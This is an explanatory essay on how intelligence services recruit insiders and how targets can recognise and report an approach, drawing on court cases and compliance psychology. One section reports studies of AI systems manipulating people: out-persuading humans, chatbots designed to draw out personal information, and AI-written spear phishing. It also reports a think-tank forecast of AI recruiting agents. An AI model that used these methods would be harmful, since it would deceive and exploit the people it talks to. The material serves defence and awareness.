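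Monitoring can also discourage people from coming forward. Shaw and Sellers note that employees already hesitate to report a colleague for fear of ruining a career. The standards add another reason to hesitate, because employees' reports of their own foreign contacts go to the same central team that looks for suspicious people. Someone who receives an odd offer on LinkedIn may reasonably wonder whether reporting it will bring her under suspicion. If she says nothing, the security office has no other way to learn about a conversation on her private phone.

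### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and other threats it attributed to the Chinese government. The campaign involved investigation and prosecution rather than workplace monitoring, but it shows what can happen when officials search a large population for a few offenders and treat foreign ties as a warning sign.

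The department's list of cases included Mallory and Yeo, who had dealt with Chinese intelligence, but many of the other cases were quite different. Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021), in an investigation for MIT Technology Review, identified 77 cases with 148 defendants. Only 19 included charges under the economic espionage law, which also covers ordinary theft of trade secrets. A growing number concerned academics accused of hiding Chinese funding or appointments. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted by then. Some cases were still pending and some defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts, so the low conviction rate does not mean that the rest were innocent.

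The academic cases went badly for the government:

- Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, stood trial for fraud and false statements after the FBI had watched him for nearly two years. The jury could not agree, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021.
- Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology denied hiding his Chinese connections. Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2022, a year after his arrest.
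- Feng Tao of the University of Kansas was found guilty on four counts. The trial judge threw out three of them, and an appeal court reversed the last in 2024.
- Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, was convicted in December 2021 of tax offences and lying about his Chinese links. Nobody charged him with spying.

The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge of national security cases, said he had found no sign that prejudice had influenced prosecutors' decisions. But he accepted that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard for prosecuting people with ties to China.

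The effects spread well beyond the defendants. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities around the time the initiative ended. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. Even so, these are people whom Chinese recruiters might well approach, and the government had made it harder for them to trust the officials to whom they would report it. (Proposals to vet the staff of AI companies by nationality raise the same problem.)

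### Warnings that organisations ignored

Some of the worst failures happened when an organisation already had the information it needed. Manning's supervisor recommended discharging her, and a psychological adviser told the Army not to deploy her. According to Shaw and Sellers, the Army ignored both. After a violent episode and a demotion, it took away her weapon but not her access to classified information. Police had recorded that Alexis believed people were following him and sending vibrations into his body, but neither his employer nor the organisation responsible for his clearance obtained those records.

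*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects similar cases, many from nuclear and military security. One is Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. His colleagues had heard him make alarming statements about Islam and suicide bombing, and the FBI had seen his emails to the extremist preacher Anwar al-Awlaki. But his superiors gave him favourable evaluations and promoted him. An investigator in Washington looked into the emails and decided, partly because of those evaluations, that interviewing Hasan was unnecessary.

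Bunn and Sagan advise managers not to assume that serious insider threats exist only in other organisations, that background checks will solve the problem, or that somebody will read the warning signs correctly. They explain that people fail to act on warning signs because supervisors dislike confrontations and paperwork, colleagues don't want to harm a friend, and each office assumes that another is dealing with the matter. More monitoring will not fix this, and it may make a real warning easier to overlook if it sends the same supervisors many more alarms.

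Official advice now puts more emphasis on what managers do after a warning. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a new edition of its insider-threat guide in September 2026, with added advice on remote work, AI and risk detection, according to *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide With New Mitigation Advice* (Mascellino, 2026). The guide recommends working directly with people who may be moving towards causing harm, and ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* reports new material on employees who leave on bad terms. Dismissal ends a person's access at once, but former employees take what they know with them, and the employer can no longer see whether they are in trouble or who has offered them work.

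## 2013 to 2026: testing the psychology of favours and small requests

Insider-risk programmes study the employee, but Burkett focused more on the case officer in his 2013 article proposing RASCLS. He thought the CIA was teaching its officers the wrong psychology. An officer who believes an agent spies only for money may treat a committed agent as hired help and stop his pay to discipline him. Christopher Felix, a post-war operations officer whom Burkett quotes, had seen American case officers do this "time and again" and thought it often led to unreliable information.

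Burkett wanted officers to learn from the American psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose book *Influence* (1984) describes six ways in which salespeople, fundraisers and confidence tricksters get people to say yes. Cialdini believes these methods work because nobody has time to think through every decision, so people rely on mental shortcuts that usually serve them well. Burkett's colleague Steve Kleinman arranged the six into the mnemonic. The right-hand column below lists what a target of online or face-to-face recruitment might notice when each method is used.

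| Means of influence | Why it can work | What a target might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocation | People feel they should repay what they receive | A new contact does an unrequested favour and later wants one back |
| Authority | People tend to go along with someone who seems important or expert | The contact hints at powerful clients or a special power to hire |
| Scarcity | People value what they may soon lose | The offer expires before there is time to ask anyone about it |
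| Commitment and consistency | People like to act in line with what they have already said and done | The contact cites earlier work as a reason to go a little further |
| Liking | People warm to those who resemble and praise them | The contact shares a surprising number of interests and admires everything |
| Social proof | People take their cue from what others do | The contact says that other consultants supply this sort of thing |

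None of these signs means much alone. A client who pays for lunch, likes the same football team and has a deadline on Friday usually has no link to a foreign intelligence service.

Burkett shows what RASCLS adds by going back to Pyotr Popov, the Soviet officer who needed money for a wife and a mistress. Popov's case officer, George Kisevalter, reminded him of an older brother who had opposed the Soviet regime. Kisevalter also helped him look competent at his job and encouraged his belief that the Soviet state had betrayed Russia's peasants. This account is fuller than one based on money alone, and helps explain why Popov kept spying for years.

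RASCLS also shares a weakness that Charney and Irvin found in MICE: an analyst can make it fit almost anyone. Most friendly relationships include some favours, some praise and some appeal to past behaviour, so anyone who looks for RASCLS in a successful recruitment will find it, and would probably find it in failed ones too if services published them. Burkett's better argument, that RASCLS rests on decades of experiments, can be checked. The most important principles to check are reciprocation and commitment, because they are supposed to explain gradual escalation.

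### Small requests

In *Compliance without pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) reported the first experiments on what psychologists now call the foot-in-the-door effect. They telephoned housewives in California and asked whether several men could come to the house and list every household product in it. About 22 per cent of women who heard only this request agreed, compared with 53 per cent of those who had answered a few questions about soap a few days earlier.

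The women might have trusted a caller they had heard from before, so Freedman and Fraser added two comparison groups. In one, the women agreed to answer questions that the caller never asked. In the other, they only heard about the organisation. Later, 33 per cent of the first group and 28 per cent of the second agreed to the visit. Neither figure was reliably higher than 22 per cent, so doing the small task seemed to matter.

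In a second experiment, researchers asked householders to put a large, ugly road-safety billboard in their front yard. Two weeks earlier, a different person had asked some of them to do something much easier.

| First request | Agreed to the billboard |
|---|---|
| None | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Display a small sign about safe driving | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Sign a petition about safe driving | 11 of 23 (48%) |
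| Display a small sign about keeping California beautiful | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Sign a petition about keeping California beautiful | 9 of 19 (47%) |

The person who asked about the billboard pretended to have no connection with the first visitor, so householders' liking for that visitor, or a feeling that they owed him something, can't explain why they agreed. A target who expects pressure only from the person who first befriended her, such as an online headhunter, could therefore miss it when it comes from a supposed client the headhunter introduces.

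Later researchers have not matched these dramatic results. Psychologists who pool such experiments often express the effect as a correlation, where 0 means that the first request made no difference and 1 means that it fully determined the answer. Freedman and Fraser's soap questions produced a correlation of about 0.3, and the matching safe-driving requests about 0.6. Reviews of later experiments generally find correlations between 0.1 and 0.2. If half of everyone asked agrees, a correlation of 0.14 means that 57 people in 100 agree after a small request and 43 in 100 agree without one. The extra 14 would be useful to a charity, but most people would have given the same answer either way.

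In some places, a small request may not make people more likely to agree to a larger one later. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes repeats of the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the small request increased agreement in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it made no significant difference in either country. The tactic may still work, since a non-significant result can conceal a small effect. People also became less willing to comply over the ten years, perhaps because strangers had asked them for too many things.

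Timing also matters. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) had either the same person or someone new follow a small request with a larger one, immediately or two days later. Agreement rose in every combination except when the same person made the larger request immediately. People were then less likely to agree than if they had never heard the small request, presumably because they recognised the tactic. After two days they apparently didn't, and recruiters often leave weeks between requests.

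### Why agreeing once might lead to agreeing again

The usual explanation is self-perception. People partly work out what they are like by watching what they do, so someone who has signed a petition may start to think of herself as a person who supports good causes. *To comply or not comply* (1975) describes a test of this idea. The researchers asked people to answer 30 questions for a public service organisation. With no earlier request, 33 per cent agreed. The figure was 52 per cent after a small request from a different organisation, and 22 per cent after a first request so large that people were expected to refuse it.

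The last figure gives some reason to turn down an early approach, since refusing once may make it easier to think of oneself as someone who refuses. But the evidence concerns questionnaires, and the later request came from a different organisation, so it doesn't show what happens when a persistent client asks again.

Self-perception is a weaker explanation for paid reports than it first appears. Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir (1979) telephoned people and asked for a 25-minute interview about household products. Of those who had received no earlier request, 45 per cent agreed, compared with 64 per cent of those who had already given a five-minute interview for nothing and 33 per cent of those who had been offered $1.50 for the short interview. The last group could tell themselves that they had done the short interview for the money, and the longer one was unpaid.

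The contractor who writes a harmless report for $400 can also explain her work by the fee. If self-perception alone produced the foot-in-the-door effect, being paid should weaken the effect of the first assignment. In a real recruitment, however, the client also pays for the second report, usually more, so she may continue simply because she wants the $1,500. The foot-in-the-door experiments are therefore closer to the unpaid favours of the Cold War than to the consulting work that recruiters have offered since 2004.

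Robert Rittle suggested in 1981 that helping changes people's view of the risks of helping more than their view of themselves. In his experiment, people waiting in a laboratory met a child struggling with a vending machine. Those who helped did not rate themselves as significantly more altruistic afterwards than people who had never met the child, but they were less inclined to think that helping a stranger leads to trouble. Critics objected that the experiment was not a proper test of foot-in-the-door, because most of the helpers had not been asked. Still, the idea applies easily to espionage. After a first report goes smoothly, the contractor has some evidence that the client is safe, but it is weak because a false consultancy would also have behaved well at that point.

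Dolinski (2009) raises a different difficulty for self-perception. People receive several requests in an ordinary day and refuse some of them, so it is hard to see why one small act of compliance should still shape how a person sees themselves two weeks later. This may be less of a problem for a handler than for an experimenter, because a handler stays in regular contact.

In arguing for consistency, Burkett also refers to Leon Festinger, whose theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people feel uncomfortable when their actions and beliefs conflict, and may change the belief to relieve the discomfort. In a standard test, students write an essay arguing against their own opinion. If the theory is right, those who feel they chose freely to write it should change their opinion more than those who had no choice. Vaidis et al. (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm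 of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the test in 39 laboratories and did not find that difference. Sleegers et al. (2024), in *When replication fails*, accept that the failure of one major procedure does not refute the theory. The failed replication still makes the theory weaker support for claims about spies.

Burkett's most striking example of consistency comes from the Korean War. Chinese interrogators got American prisoners to admit that life in the United States was not perfect, then had them write down, expand and defend the admission. Some airmen eventually claimed on film to have dropped germ bombs. Burkett says the interrogators achieved this without threats, torture or rewards for lying. But the paper he cites is by Albert Biderman, who became known for a chart of the captors' coercive methods that includes isolation, exhaustion and threats. Prisoners subjected to such methods are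 a poor guide to how a contractor who can break off contact will behave.

### Favours

Dennis Regan reported the best-known experiment on reciprocation in *Effects of a Favor and Liking on Compliance* (1971). He paired each of his male student participants with another man who was secretly working for him. In some sessions this man went out during a break and came back with a Coca-Cola for each of them. He later asked every participant to buy some raffle tickets. Those who had received the drink bought roughly twice as many as those who had not, although even one ticket cost more than the drink.

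Regan also arranged for participants to overhear the man being either pleasant or rude on the telephone, but this made only a small difference to how many tickets they bought. Regan concluded that they were responding more to a social rule about repaying favours than to affection for the man. People can therefore feel indebted to someone they don't much like, and a target who watches only for charm might not see an awkward but generous acquaintance as a risk.

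The sense of obligation may not last long. Burger, Horita and colleagues (1997) also surprised students with a soft drink. These students were more likely to help than students who had received nothing when the giver asked for a favour at the end of the session, but not when he asked a week later. One lunch with a friendly diplomat probably doesn't leave an official feeling obliged for months either. But the diplomat in the CIA's 1966 account kept sending tickets and invitations, which would renew the obligation each time.

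Reciprocation also explains lunches better than it explains fees. When a client pays $400 for a report worth $400, neither side owes the other anything. The contractor might feel indebted if he overpaid her, or paid before she had delivered, as Gennadi Zakharov did with the student Leakh Bhoge. If he pays a fair price for harmless work, she wants to keep him as a client. That may be just as useful to the recruiter, but it is not the effect Regan measured.

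Burkett uses the term "rejection and retreat" for a way to create an obligation without giving anything away. A Boy Scout once asked Cialdini to buy a five-dollar ticket to a circus. When Cialdini hesitated, the boy offered him chocolate bars at a dollar each, and Cialdini bought two, although he says he doesn't like chocolate. The cheaper offer seemed like a concession, and Cialdini felt he should make one too.

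Cialdini and his colleagues tested this in 1975. They asked students to spend two hours a week for at least two years working with young offenders. After the students refused, the researchers asked whether they would take a group of young offenders to the zoo for one afternoon. Half agreed, compared with 17 per cent of students who were asked only about the zoo. Genschow and colleagues repeated the study with 410 people on the Cologne campus, according to *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. *Does social psychology persist over half a century* reports similar rates of agreement to those of 45 years earlier. The finding held up much better than foot-in-the-door did in Poland and Ukraine.

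But these experiments show a clearer effect on whether people agree to a request than on whether they carry it out. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) pools 35 years of them. Across 78 results, the technique's correlation with agreement was 0.126, or about 13 more people in 100 agreeing if half agree overall. Across 39 results on whether people then did what was asked, the correlation was 0.052 and not statistically significant. Someone who has promised a recruiter a document still has to find, copy and send it, and can change her mind at each step.

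The 1975 finding that refusing a large request made people less helpful seems to contradict this. But in that study a different organisation made the second request, which probably explains the result. That organisation had not backed down from anything, so people had no concession to return. The danger for a target is therefore a client who responds to a refusal by asking for less. If she won't send a document, he might ask her to summarise it instead. The summary may break the same rule, but sending it can feel like meeting him halfway.

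### What people think they have given away

People know when they have accepted lunch or written a report, but they are less aware of what they have revealed in conversation. The best evidence of this comes from research on a German interrogator.

Hanns Scharff questioned captured Allied airmen for the German air force during the Second World War. He was friendly and rarely pressed anyone for an answer. He gave the impression that he already knew almost everything, so prisoners saw little harm in talking. Pär Anders Granhag, Simon Oleszkiewicz and other psychologists turned his approach into a technique they could compare with ordinary questioning.

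In their usual experiment, participants play people who know some details of a planned terrorist attack. They have reasons both to help the police and to hold back, so the researchers tell them to reveal neither too much nor too little. Some talk to an interviewer who uses Scharff's approach, and others answer open and direct questions. The researchers count the details that were new to the interviewer and ask participants how much new information they think they gave.

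Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Cancino Montecinos reported in *The Scharff-Technique* (2014) that participants gave more new information when interviewed with Scharff's approach than when asked direct questions. Participants interviewed this way also had more trouble telling what the interviewer wanted to know, and they underestimated how much they had revealed, while those asked direct questions overestimated it. Luke pooled the available experiments in 2021 and also found that sources gave more new information on average under Scharff's approach. Many of the studies share authors and use a similar role-play, so they are not fully independent of one another.

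The misjudgement is understandable, because confirming what someone already seems to know doesn't feel like giving anything away. Suppose the contractor's client remarks that the ministry has obviously picked the northern shipyard for its patrol boats, and the contractor replies that she wouldn't assume that. If only two yards were competing, she has effectively told the client which one won, but she may remember being rather careful.

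This makes "Did I say anything sensitive?" a poor test of whether to tell the security office, because the people who have given away the most may sincerely answer no. The old CIA advice to report the odd contact itself avoids this problem, since people don't have to remember exactly what they said.

The role-play differs from a real approach in two ways that have opposite effects on how much people reveal. Participants had permission to reveal some information, so they probably gave away more than an employee who intended to reveal nothing. But they also knew they were being interviewed, which gave them more reason to keep track of what they revealed than someone who thinks they are just chatting at a conference.

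### Months, crimes and people with clearances

Most of these experiments last minutes, and the longer ones allow a few days or weeks between two requests. Shriver's recruiters stayed in touch with him for more than five years. Such a long relationship gives a handler many chances to renew a favour or take a further step, but it also gives the target time to wonder why, for example, a consultancy wants information about rocket launchers. No experiment shows which of these matters more. It would also be a mistake to estimate the effect of 20 small requests by multiplying the effect of one, because the people who agreed to the first few are no longer a random group.

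The requests differ even more than the timescales. Participants were asked to accept a billboard or go on a trip to the zoo, neither of which could send them to prison. Fear ought to make people less compliant when they recognise that a request is criminal, but with gradual escalation they may not recognise it until they have already done something they want to hide. Laboratory experiments reveal little about that pressure, because participants can leave with nothing to hide.

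Psychologists also mostly studied students and householders, who had no reason to suspect the person asking. Cleared staff have training, rules and much more to lose, but they may also be overconfident. Korbein Schultz broke rules he had taught to his unit. Ethics committees will not let researchers befriend defence contractors for a year and then ask them for secrets, so these effects will probably remain untested on cleared staff.

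Court cases also lack the comparison group that Freedman and Fraser had, so it is hard to tell whether an earlier harmless request made any difference. Suppose 400 people write a harmless report for a false consultancy, and 20 of them would have sold a restricted document to anyone who asked and paid. If the recruiter asks all 400 for such a document, he will find those 20 even if writing the report changed nobody. Each of them will then have a history that looks like step-by-step persuasion. If writing the report did make people more willing, he might find 25 or 30, but nobody could tell from their case files which ones it had changed.

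Small requests may therefore identify people who are already willing as much as they persuade others. Schultz told his contact that he wanted a long-term partnership before the contact had asked for anything restricted, which suggests he was already willing. Bergersen's case, which involved dinners, trips and an offer of partnership in a firm, looks more like persuasion. A well-timed warning to staff could stop someone whom a recruiter is gradually persuading, but it would be less likely to stop someone who was willing from the start.

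Even modest effects are some cause for concern. Raising the share of people who agree by a few percentage points would help a recruiter with 400 résumés, though it would be of little use to a handler who needs one particular official to say yes.

### Experiments with language models

Recruiters with many targets still have to spend time talking to them. Researchers have begun to test how much of that talking an AI system can do. None of the experiments below involved espionage, but some measured what people did with their money or personal information.

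The strongest recent result on persuasion is *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. The AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result weakens the objection that machines can change only what people say in a survey. However, giving to charity is legal and respectable, and donors don't have to hide it from their employers.

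Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) studied elicitation more directly in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. They randomly assigned 502 people to talk either to ordinary chatbots or to chatbots that the researchers had designed to collect personal details. The chatbots designed to collect details obtained significantly more of them. The most effective versions relied on the social side of conversation. People told these versions more without seeing them as especially risky, which resembles the Scharff findings. A recruiter also wants personal details early on. But the participants were volunteers talking about themselves, with no duty to keep the information secret, so the trial can't show how readily someone would discuss a classified project.

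Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested targeted phishing, meaning deceptive emails tailored to one person, by emailing 101 participants and recording who clicked on a link. The click rate was 12 per cent for ordinary junk email, 54 per cent for emails written by human experts, 54 per cent for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56 per cent when a person helped the AI. With about 25 people in each group, the difference between 54 and 56 per cent is not meaningful, but the gap between either and 12 per cent is too large to attribute to chance. The AI system matched the experts with a small fraction of the labour. A click takes a second and can be a mistake, so the results are evidence about getting a target's attention, not about what she would do over the following months.

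Forecasts go much further. *The Digital Case Officer*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank in the Washington area, draws on workshops with former intelligence officers, lawyers and people from the AI industry that began in early 2025. Looking one to three years ahead, it predicts AI systems that can identify possible agents, build psychological profiles and hold hundreds of long conversations at once. It urges American agencies to adopt these systems, and predicts that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea will use similar tools to find recruits inside those agencies.

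The document opens with a story set in 2028. An AI system notices a dissatisfied foreign researcher from his anonymous posts and travel records, chats with him on a technical message board for a week, and passes him to a human officer once he seems interested. A language model wrote the story, and the researcher in it responds just as the plan requires. The story is useful for showing what some former officials have in mind, but it is not evidence that the method works.

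SCSP is also inconsistent about trust. Its summary says that AI can build "rapport and trust" in long conversations, but a few pages later it calls persuading someone to betray their country "a complex psychological and emotional process that an algorithm cannot perform". The experiments on persuasion make the second claim less certain than it may have seemed in 2025, although nobody has published a test of anything close to betrayal. The document's safeguards depend on a human officer making the final decision to recruit, a rule that a hostile service need not adopt. The rule exists partly because a machine might exploit a personal tragedy that a decent officer would leave alone.

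The AI in the 2028 story only has to keep many harmless conversations going and notice which people might be worth a human officer's time. It doesn't have to talk anyone into treason. The experiments on persuasion, personal disclosure and phishing give some reason to think that current systems could do the AI's part. If so, a patient and attentive correspondent would be weaker evidence to the target that anyone had taken a personal interest in her, and she might tell it a good deal before a human officer read any of the conversation.

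## 2017 to 2026: how targets recognise and report an approach

In December 2017 Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, published the names of LinkedIn profiles that it said Chinese intelligence had invented. The profiles were of supposed headhunters, consultants or researchers. The BfV said Chinese intelligence had used such profiles to contact more than 10,000 Germans. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless.

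A list of names helps only people who have heard from someone on it, and a recruiter can open a new account in minutes. Later campaigns have mostly described how recruiters behave, which is harder for them to change than their names. But honest clients do many of the same things, so a target who has read the guidance carefully may still be unable to tell whether a message came from a recruiter.

### What the warnings describe

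Britain's Think Before You Link campaign began in April 2021. NPSA's predecessor, which ran it, said that hostile states had used fake profiles to approach at least 10,000 British people over five years. The campaign told people to watch for flattery, urgency, offers that sound exclusive or too good to be true, and a lack of detail about the employer. It also warned about recruiters who praise the job but hardly check whether the candidate can do it. This was a useful sign because a genuine employer wants to avoid hiring someone incapable, but it doesn't identify recruiters who now commission a trial report, since they appear to be checking the candidate's ability.

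American guidance gives more detail about the work itself. NCSC also lists unsolicited invitations to review a paper, speak at a conference or share unpublished research as signs of elicitation. Some expert networks have sent employees of defence contractors written questions that the employees could answer only by revealing export-controlled or sensitive information. In 2023 someone from a country under American sanctions emailed an academic who was also a cleared contractor and proposed collaborating on advanced missiles, though the sender claimed expertise in an unrelated field.

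In June 2024 the US Army warned staff that foreign services were asking innocuous questions on Reddit and Discord and gradually making them more sensitive, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel*. Some questions asked only for an opinion on Taiwan, Ukraine or Israel. The Army also warned of "disproportionate payment", such as $1,000 for a two-page paper or a free trip to China, Hong Kong or Macao. In November 2025 its intelligence chief, Lieutenant General Anthony Hale, sent more than a million people a memo about fake companies and recruiters, and warned that their families were also targets.

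MI5's alert to Parliament that same month warned that officers using false profiles want "non-public" and "insider" insights from the start, according to Firstpost's *How China is using LinkedIn ‘headhunters’ to spy on British lawmakers* (2025). If so, a target may notice a warning sign in the first advertisement. One of Amanda Qiu's advertisements asked for "insiders" in politics or economics.

AI companies have begun to give similar warnings. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes an OpenAI training scenario in which a spy with a child keeps turning up at a San Francisco playground, befriends an employee who is there with their own child, and asks about the employee's work. But parents at playgrounds often make small talk about work, and many come back every week. An employee who took the scenario literally would suspect many innocent people and probably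 give up trying to spot spies.

### Which signs separate a recruiter from a client

Suppose 1,000 people with sensitive jobs each receive an unexpected offer of consulting work, and 10 of the offers come from a foreign intelligence service. The numbers below are invented, so only the contrast between the rows matters.

| What the client does at some point | False clients (of 10) | Honest clients (of 990) | Chance that a client who does this is false |
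|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the target's experience | 9 | 700 | 1% |
| Leaves the final client vague at first | 8 | 400 | 2% |
| Pays from a stranger's account | 6 | 20 | 23% |
| Offers more for non-public detail | 7 | 10 | 41% |
| Asks the target to hide the work from her employer | 5 | 5 | 50% |

Flattery barely changes the chance that a client is dishonest, which was already 1 per cent. The behaviours in the last three rows raise it much more, because honest clients rarely do those things. Even then, at least half of the clients in each row are honest, so the target would be right to stop and ask for advice but not to accuse anybody.

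Good pay, like flattery, is weak evidence of an approach by an intelligence service. A consultant who charges $250 an hour could plausibly bill $1,000 for a carefully researched two-page paper that took four hours. NCSC describes a South Korean consulting firm that offered semiconductor experts upwards of $300 an hour and was a front for the Chinese army. The rate alone would hardly have revealed that. A fee that rises with the secrecy of the material, as Korbein Schultz's did, is much stronger evidence.

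The stronger signs can also have innocent explanations. Expert networks routinely conceal their clients, but a reputable one has a contract and a compliance department, and normally tells consultants not to disclose confidential information. A hidden client is more worrying when nobody can check the intermediary either, or when the intermediary won't say what kind of organisation is paying even when asked directly. Similarly, a payroll company may pay on a client's behalf, but its name should appear in the paperwork.

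Honest clients often protect their plans by asking consultants to sign a confidentiality agreement. Such an agreement does not normally stop a consultant from telling her employer that she has a second job. A client who wants her to conceal the job itself, or to keep it from a security office, has a reason other than protecting those plans.

Bad English used to be a popular warning sign and is still somewhat useful, but good English doesn't show that an approach is genuine. Max Lesser has found more than 100 websites in a wider network that he links to China, some of them with awkward phrasing, according to Nextgov/FCW. One supposed consultancy had posted the same article twice, apparently copied from the newspaper The Hill. Nobody has shown in court who runs these sites, and the Chinese embassy in Washington objects to talk of "spy risks" without factual basis. Steptoe, a law firm, summarises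 an FBI video in which the bureau's counterintelligence chief, Roman Rozhavsky, describes recruiters using AI-generated personas, whose messages often contain no mistakes.

Another site on Lesser's list advertised for an analyst with the "ability to obtain a U.S. security clearance". Legitimate defence contractors use almost the same words, so an applicant learns more by checking whether the company has any government work that would require a clearance.

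A contact's nationality is also a poor sign of a threat, and staff who watch for foreigners may offend many innocent people and miss the recruiter. Most foreign colleagues and clients are no threat, and a recruiter who wants to hide a connection with China can claim to be in Boston or Germany, as on several of Lesser's sites. Jun Wei Yeo was Singaporean, and Tai Shen Kuo told his source that the information was for Taiwan.

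The weak signs tend to appear before the strong ones. Ouellette (2026), in *Your Next Insider Threat May Start with a Job Application*, writes that people may not recognise the risk because requests change gradually, and that by the time they become uneasy they have probably shared something sensitive. A target who waits for strong evidence may therefore wait too long. It makes more sense to mention an offer to somebody while the evidence is still weak, since this takes little effort, and to stop work once the evidence is strong.

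### Five contacts with a fictional tester

Owen, a hypothetical freelance tester, spends two days a week trying to make an AI company's unreleased model give dangerous answers and writing up what he finds. He has never seen the model's code, but he knows which tests it fails and roughly when the company hopes to release it.

A small research firm first contacts Owen through a professional networking site. It has read one of his articles and offers him $600 for a report on the market for AI testing, based on public sources. An honest firm would make the same offer. So far, all he would reveal by replying is that he is looking for work. He should check whether his contract allows the work, look the firm up without relying on the links it sent him, and ask who wants the report. He should also tell the AI company about the offer now, before he has done anything he would need to explain.

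A week later Owen has a call with a project manager, who keeps the camera off, perhaps only because they dislike being on video. The manager first asks about his experience, as an honest client would, but after a few minutes asks who runs his team, how many testers it has and whether any of the others freelance. These questions have little to do with whether Owen can write a market report. He should keep to what is on his public CV and not discuss his colleagues. He should also write down the manager's questions soon after the call, because the Scharff experiments suggest that he may misjudge how much he gave away.

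Owen writes the report from company websites and news articles, and the third contact is a friendly note saying the firm has paid him. Prompt payment is normal, but the money came from the personal account of a man not named in the contract. Owen should ask the firm in writing who paid him and why, keep the bank record, and tell the AI company's security team before he accepts any more work. He did nothing wrong by writing the first report if his contract allowed it.

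The fourth contact is an offer of $1,800 for a second report, this one on what testers are finding in unreleased models. The manager also wants to move the conversation to an encrypted app. The fee has tripled, and Owen could earn it only by using what he has learned under contract. That makes the offer suspicious, even though honest clients also use encrypted apps and investors always want fresh information. He should decline briefly, save the messages and report the offer the same day.

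The target doesn't need to work out who the client is, because a foreign service, a rival company and an investor looking for an advantage would all be asking him to break the same contract.

The manager takes the refusal well. In the fifth contact he asks for much less, only whether the model's release is likely to be delayed, and suggests that Owen need not mention it to the AI company. The answer is still a secret, and now the manager wants Owen to hide the request from the company. An honest client might also come back with a smaller job, but it would be one that Owen could do from public sources. Owen should not reply, even to say that he doesn't know, and should pass the message to the security team.

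A target who has already let something slip should report that too. He shouldn't play along to collect evidence unless investigators ask him to. Leakh Bhoge reported Zakharov immediately, then played along under the FBI's direction. Kevin Mallory said he was running his own sting, but a jury convicted him.

### What real targets noticed

The people who talk publicly about an approach are nearly always those who recognised it or turned it down. Their accounts show what an approach can look like, but not how many other people were approached without noticing.

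One of the firms linked to Lesser's network contacted a former senior State Department official with national security responsibilities. It offered to pay for an analysis of American policy plans for Venezuela, a few weeks before the United States captured the country's leader, Nicolás Maduro. "They knew their target well here," the official told Nextgov/FCW, which first reported the approach in January 2026. The official spoke anonymously and wanted to warn others.

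An honest offer could just as naturally have matched the official's career closely. The word "plans" is a stronger warning sign. An analyst can discuss a government's announced policy from newspapers, but a former official is valuable on its plans mainly because of what he or she remembers or can find out from friends who still work there.

James Price, a former Conservative special adviser in Britain, received a message from the Amanda Qiu profile about a part-time job as a "think tank expert". The message used an abbreviation for the client, and Price asked what it meant. The reply named a Chinese company that made small lithium batteries and described its business, according to Firstpost. Price did not answer. He later called the attempt very worrying. The Chinese embassy in London dismissed MI5's claims as fabrication.

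Price's one question was a good test. The reply identified the supposed client but gave no reason for a battery manufacturer to want a former political adviser. An honest recruiter could probably have explained that in a sentence, perhaps by mentioning a planned British factory. A careless recruiter could also have written the reply, but Price had learned enough to lose interest without accusing anyone of spying.

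In 2026 a Google AI engineer met a woman while exercising in a New York gym. Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google* recounts the story from a New York Times investigation published that December. She said she came from a Californian town near his hometown and loved climbing, as he did. He turned down her dinner invitation, and the next day he met her again near his hotel.

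The coincidences made the engineer suspicious, although she had apparently not yet asked him for any information. He reported them to Google's security team, which later told him that she was very probably a spy. That is a company's assessment, and the account mentions no charge. Many people climb and many come from California, but all the coincidences together, with a second meeting in a city of more than eight million people, are much less likely to be chance.

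NCSC describes a professor of aerospace engineering in Michigan who noticed a problem much later. He had agreed to supervise a Chinese student who said she came from a civilian institution, but she turned out to be connected with a college for military officers. The professor admitted she had pressed him for sensitive information about his work and seemed to want it for military satellites. NCSC names neither of them and does not mention a prosecution. As her supervisor, he would have expected questions about his research, which made it harder to tell when they went too far.

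### Does training work?

The best experiment on security training concerns phishing emails. Grant Ho and colleagues reported it in 2025 in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. Over eight months, they sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. They randomly assigned employees to receive various kinds of training after clicking a phishing link, or no training.

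The training made very little difference. Employees who received it failed the tests 1.7 percentage points less often than those who did not. Those who had recently finished the compulsory annual course did no better than those who had taken it long before. About three-quarters of the time, people spent a minute or less on the training page. Those who completed an interactive version were 19 per cent less likely to click on later emails, but they had chosen to complete it and may already have been more careful.

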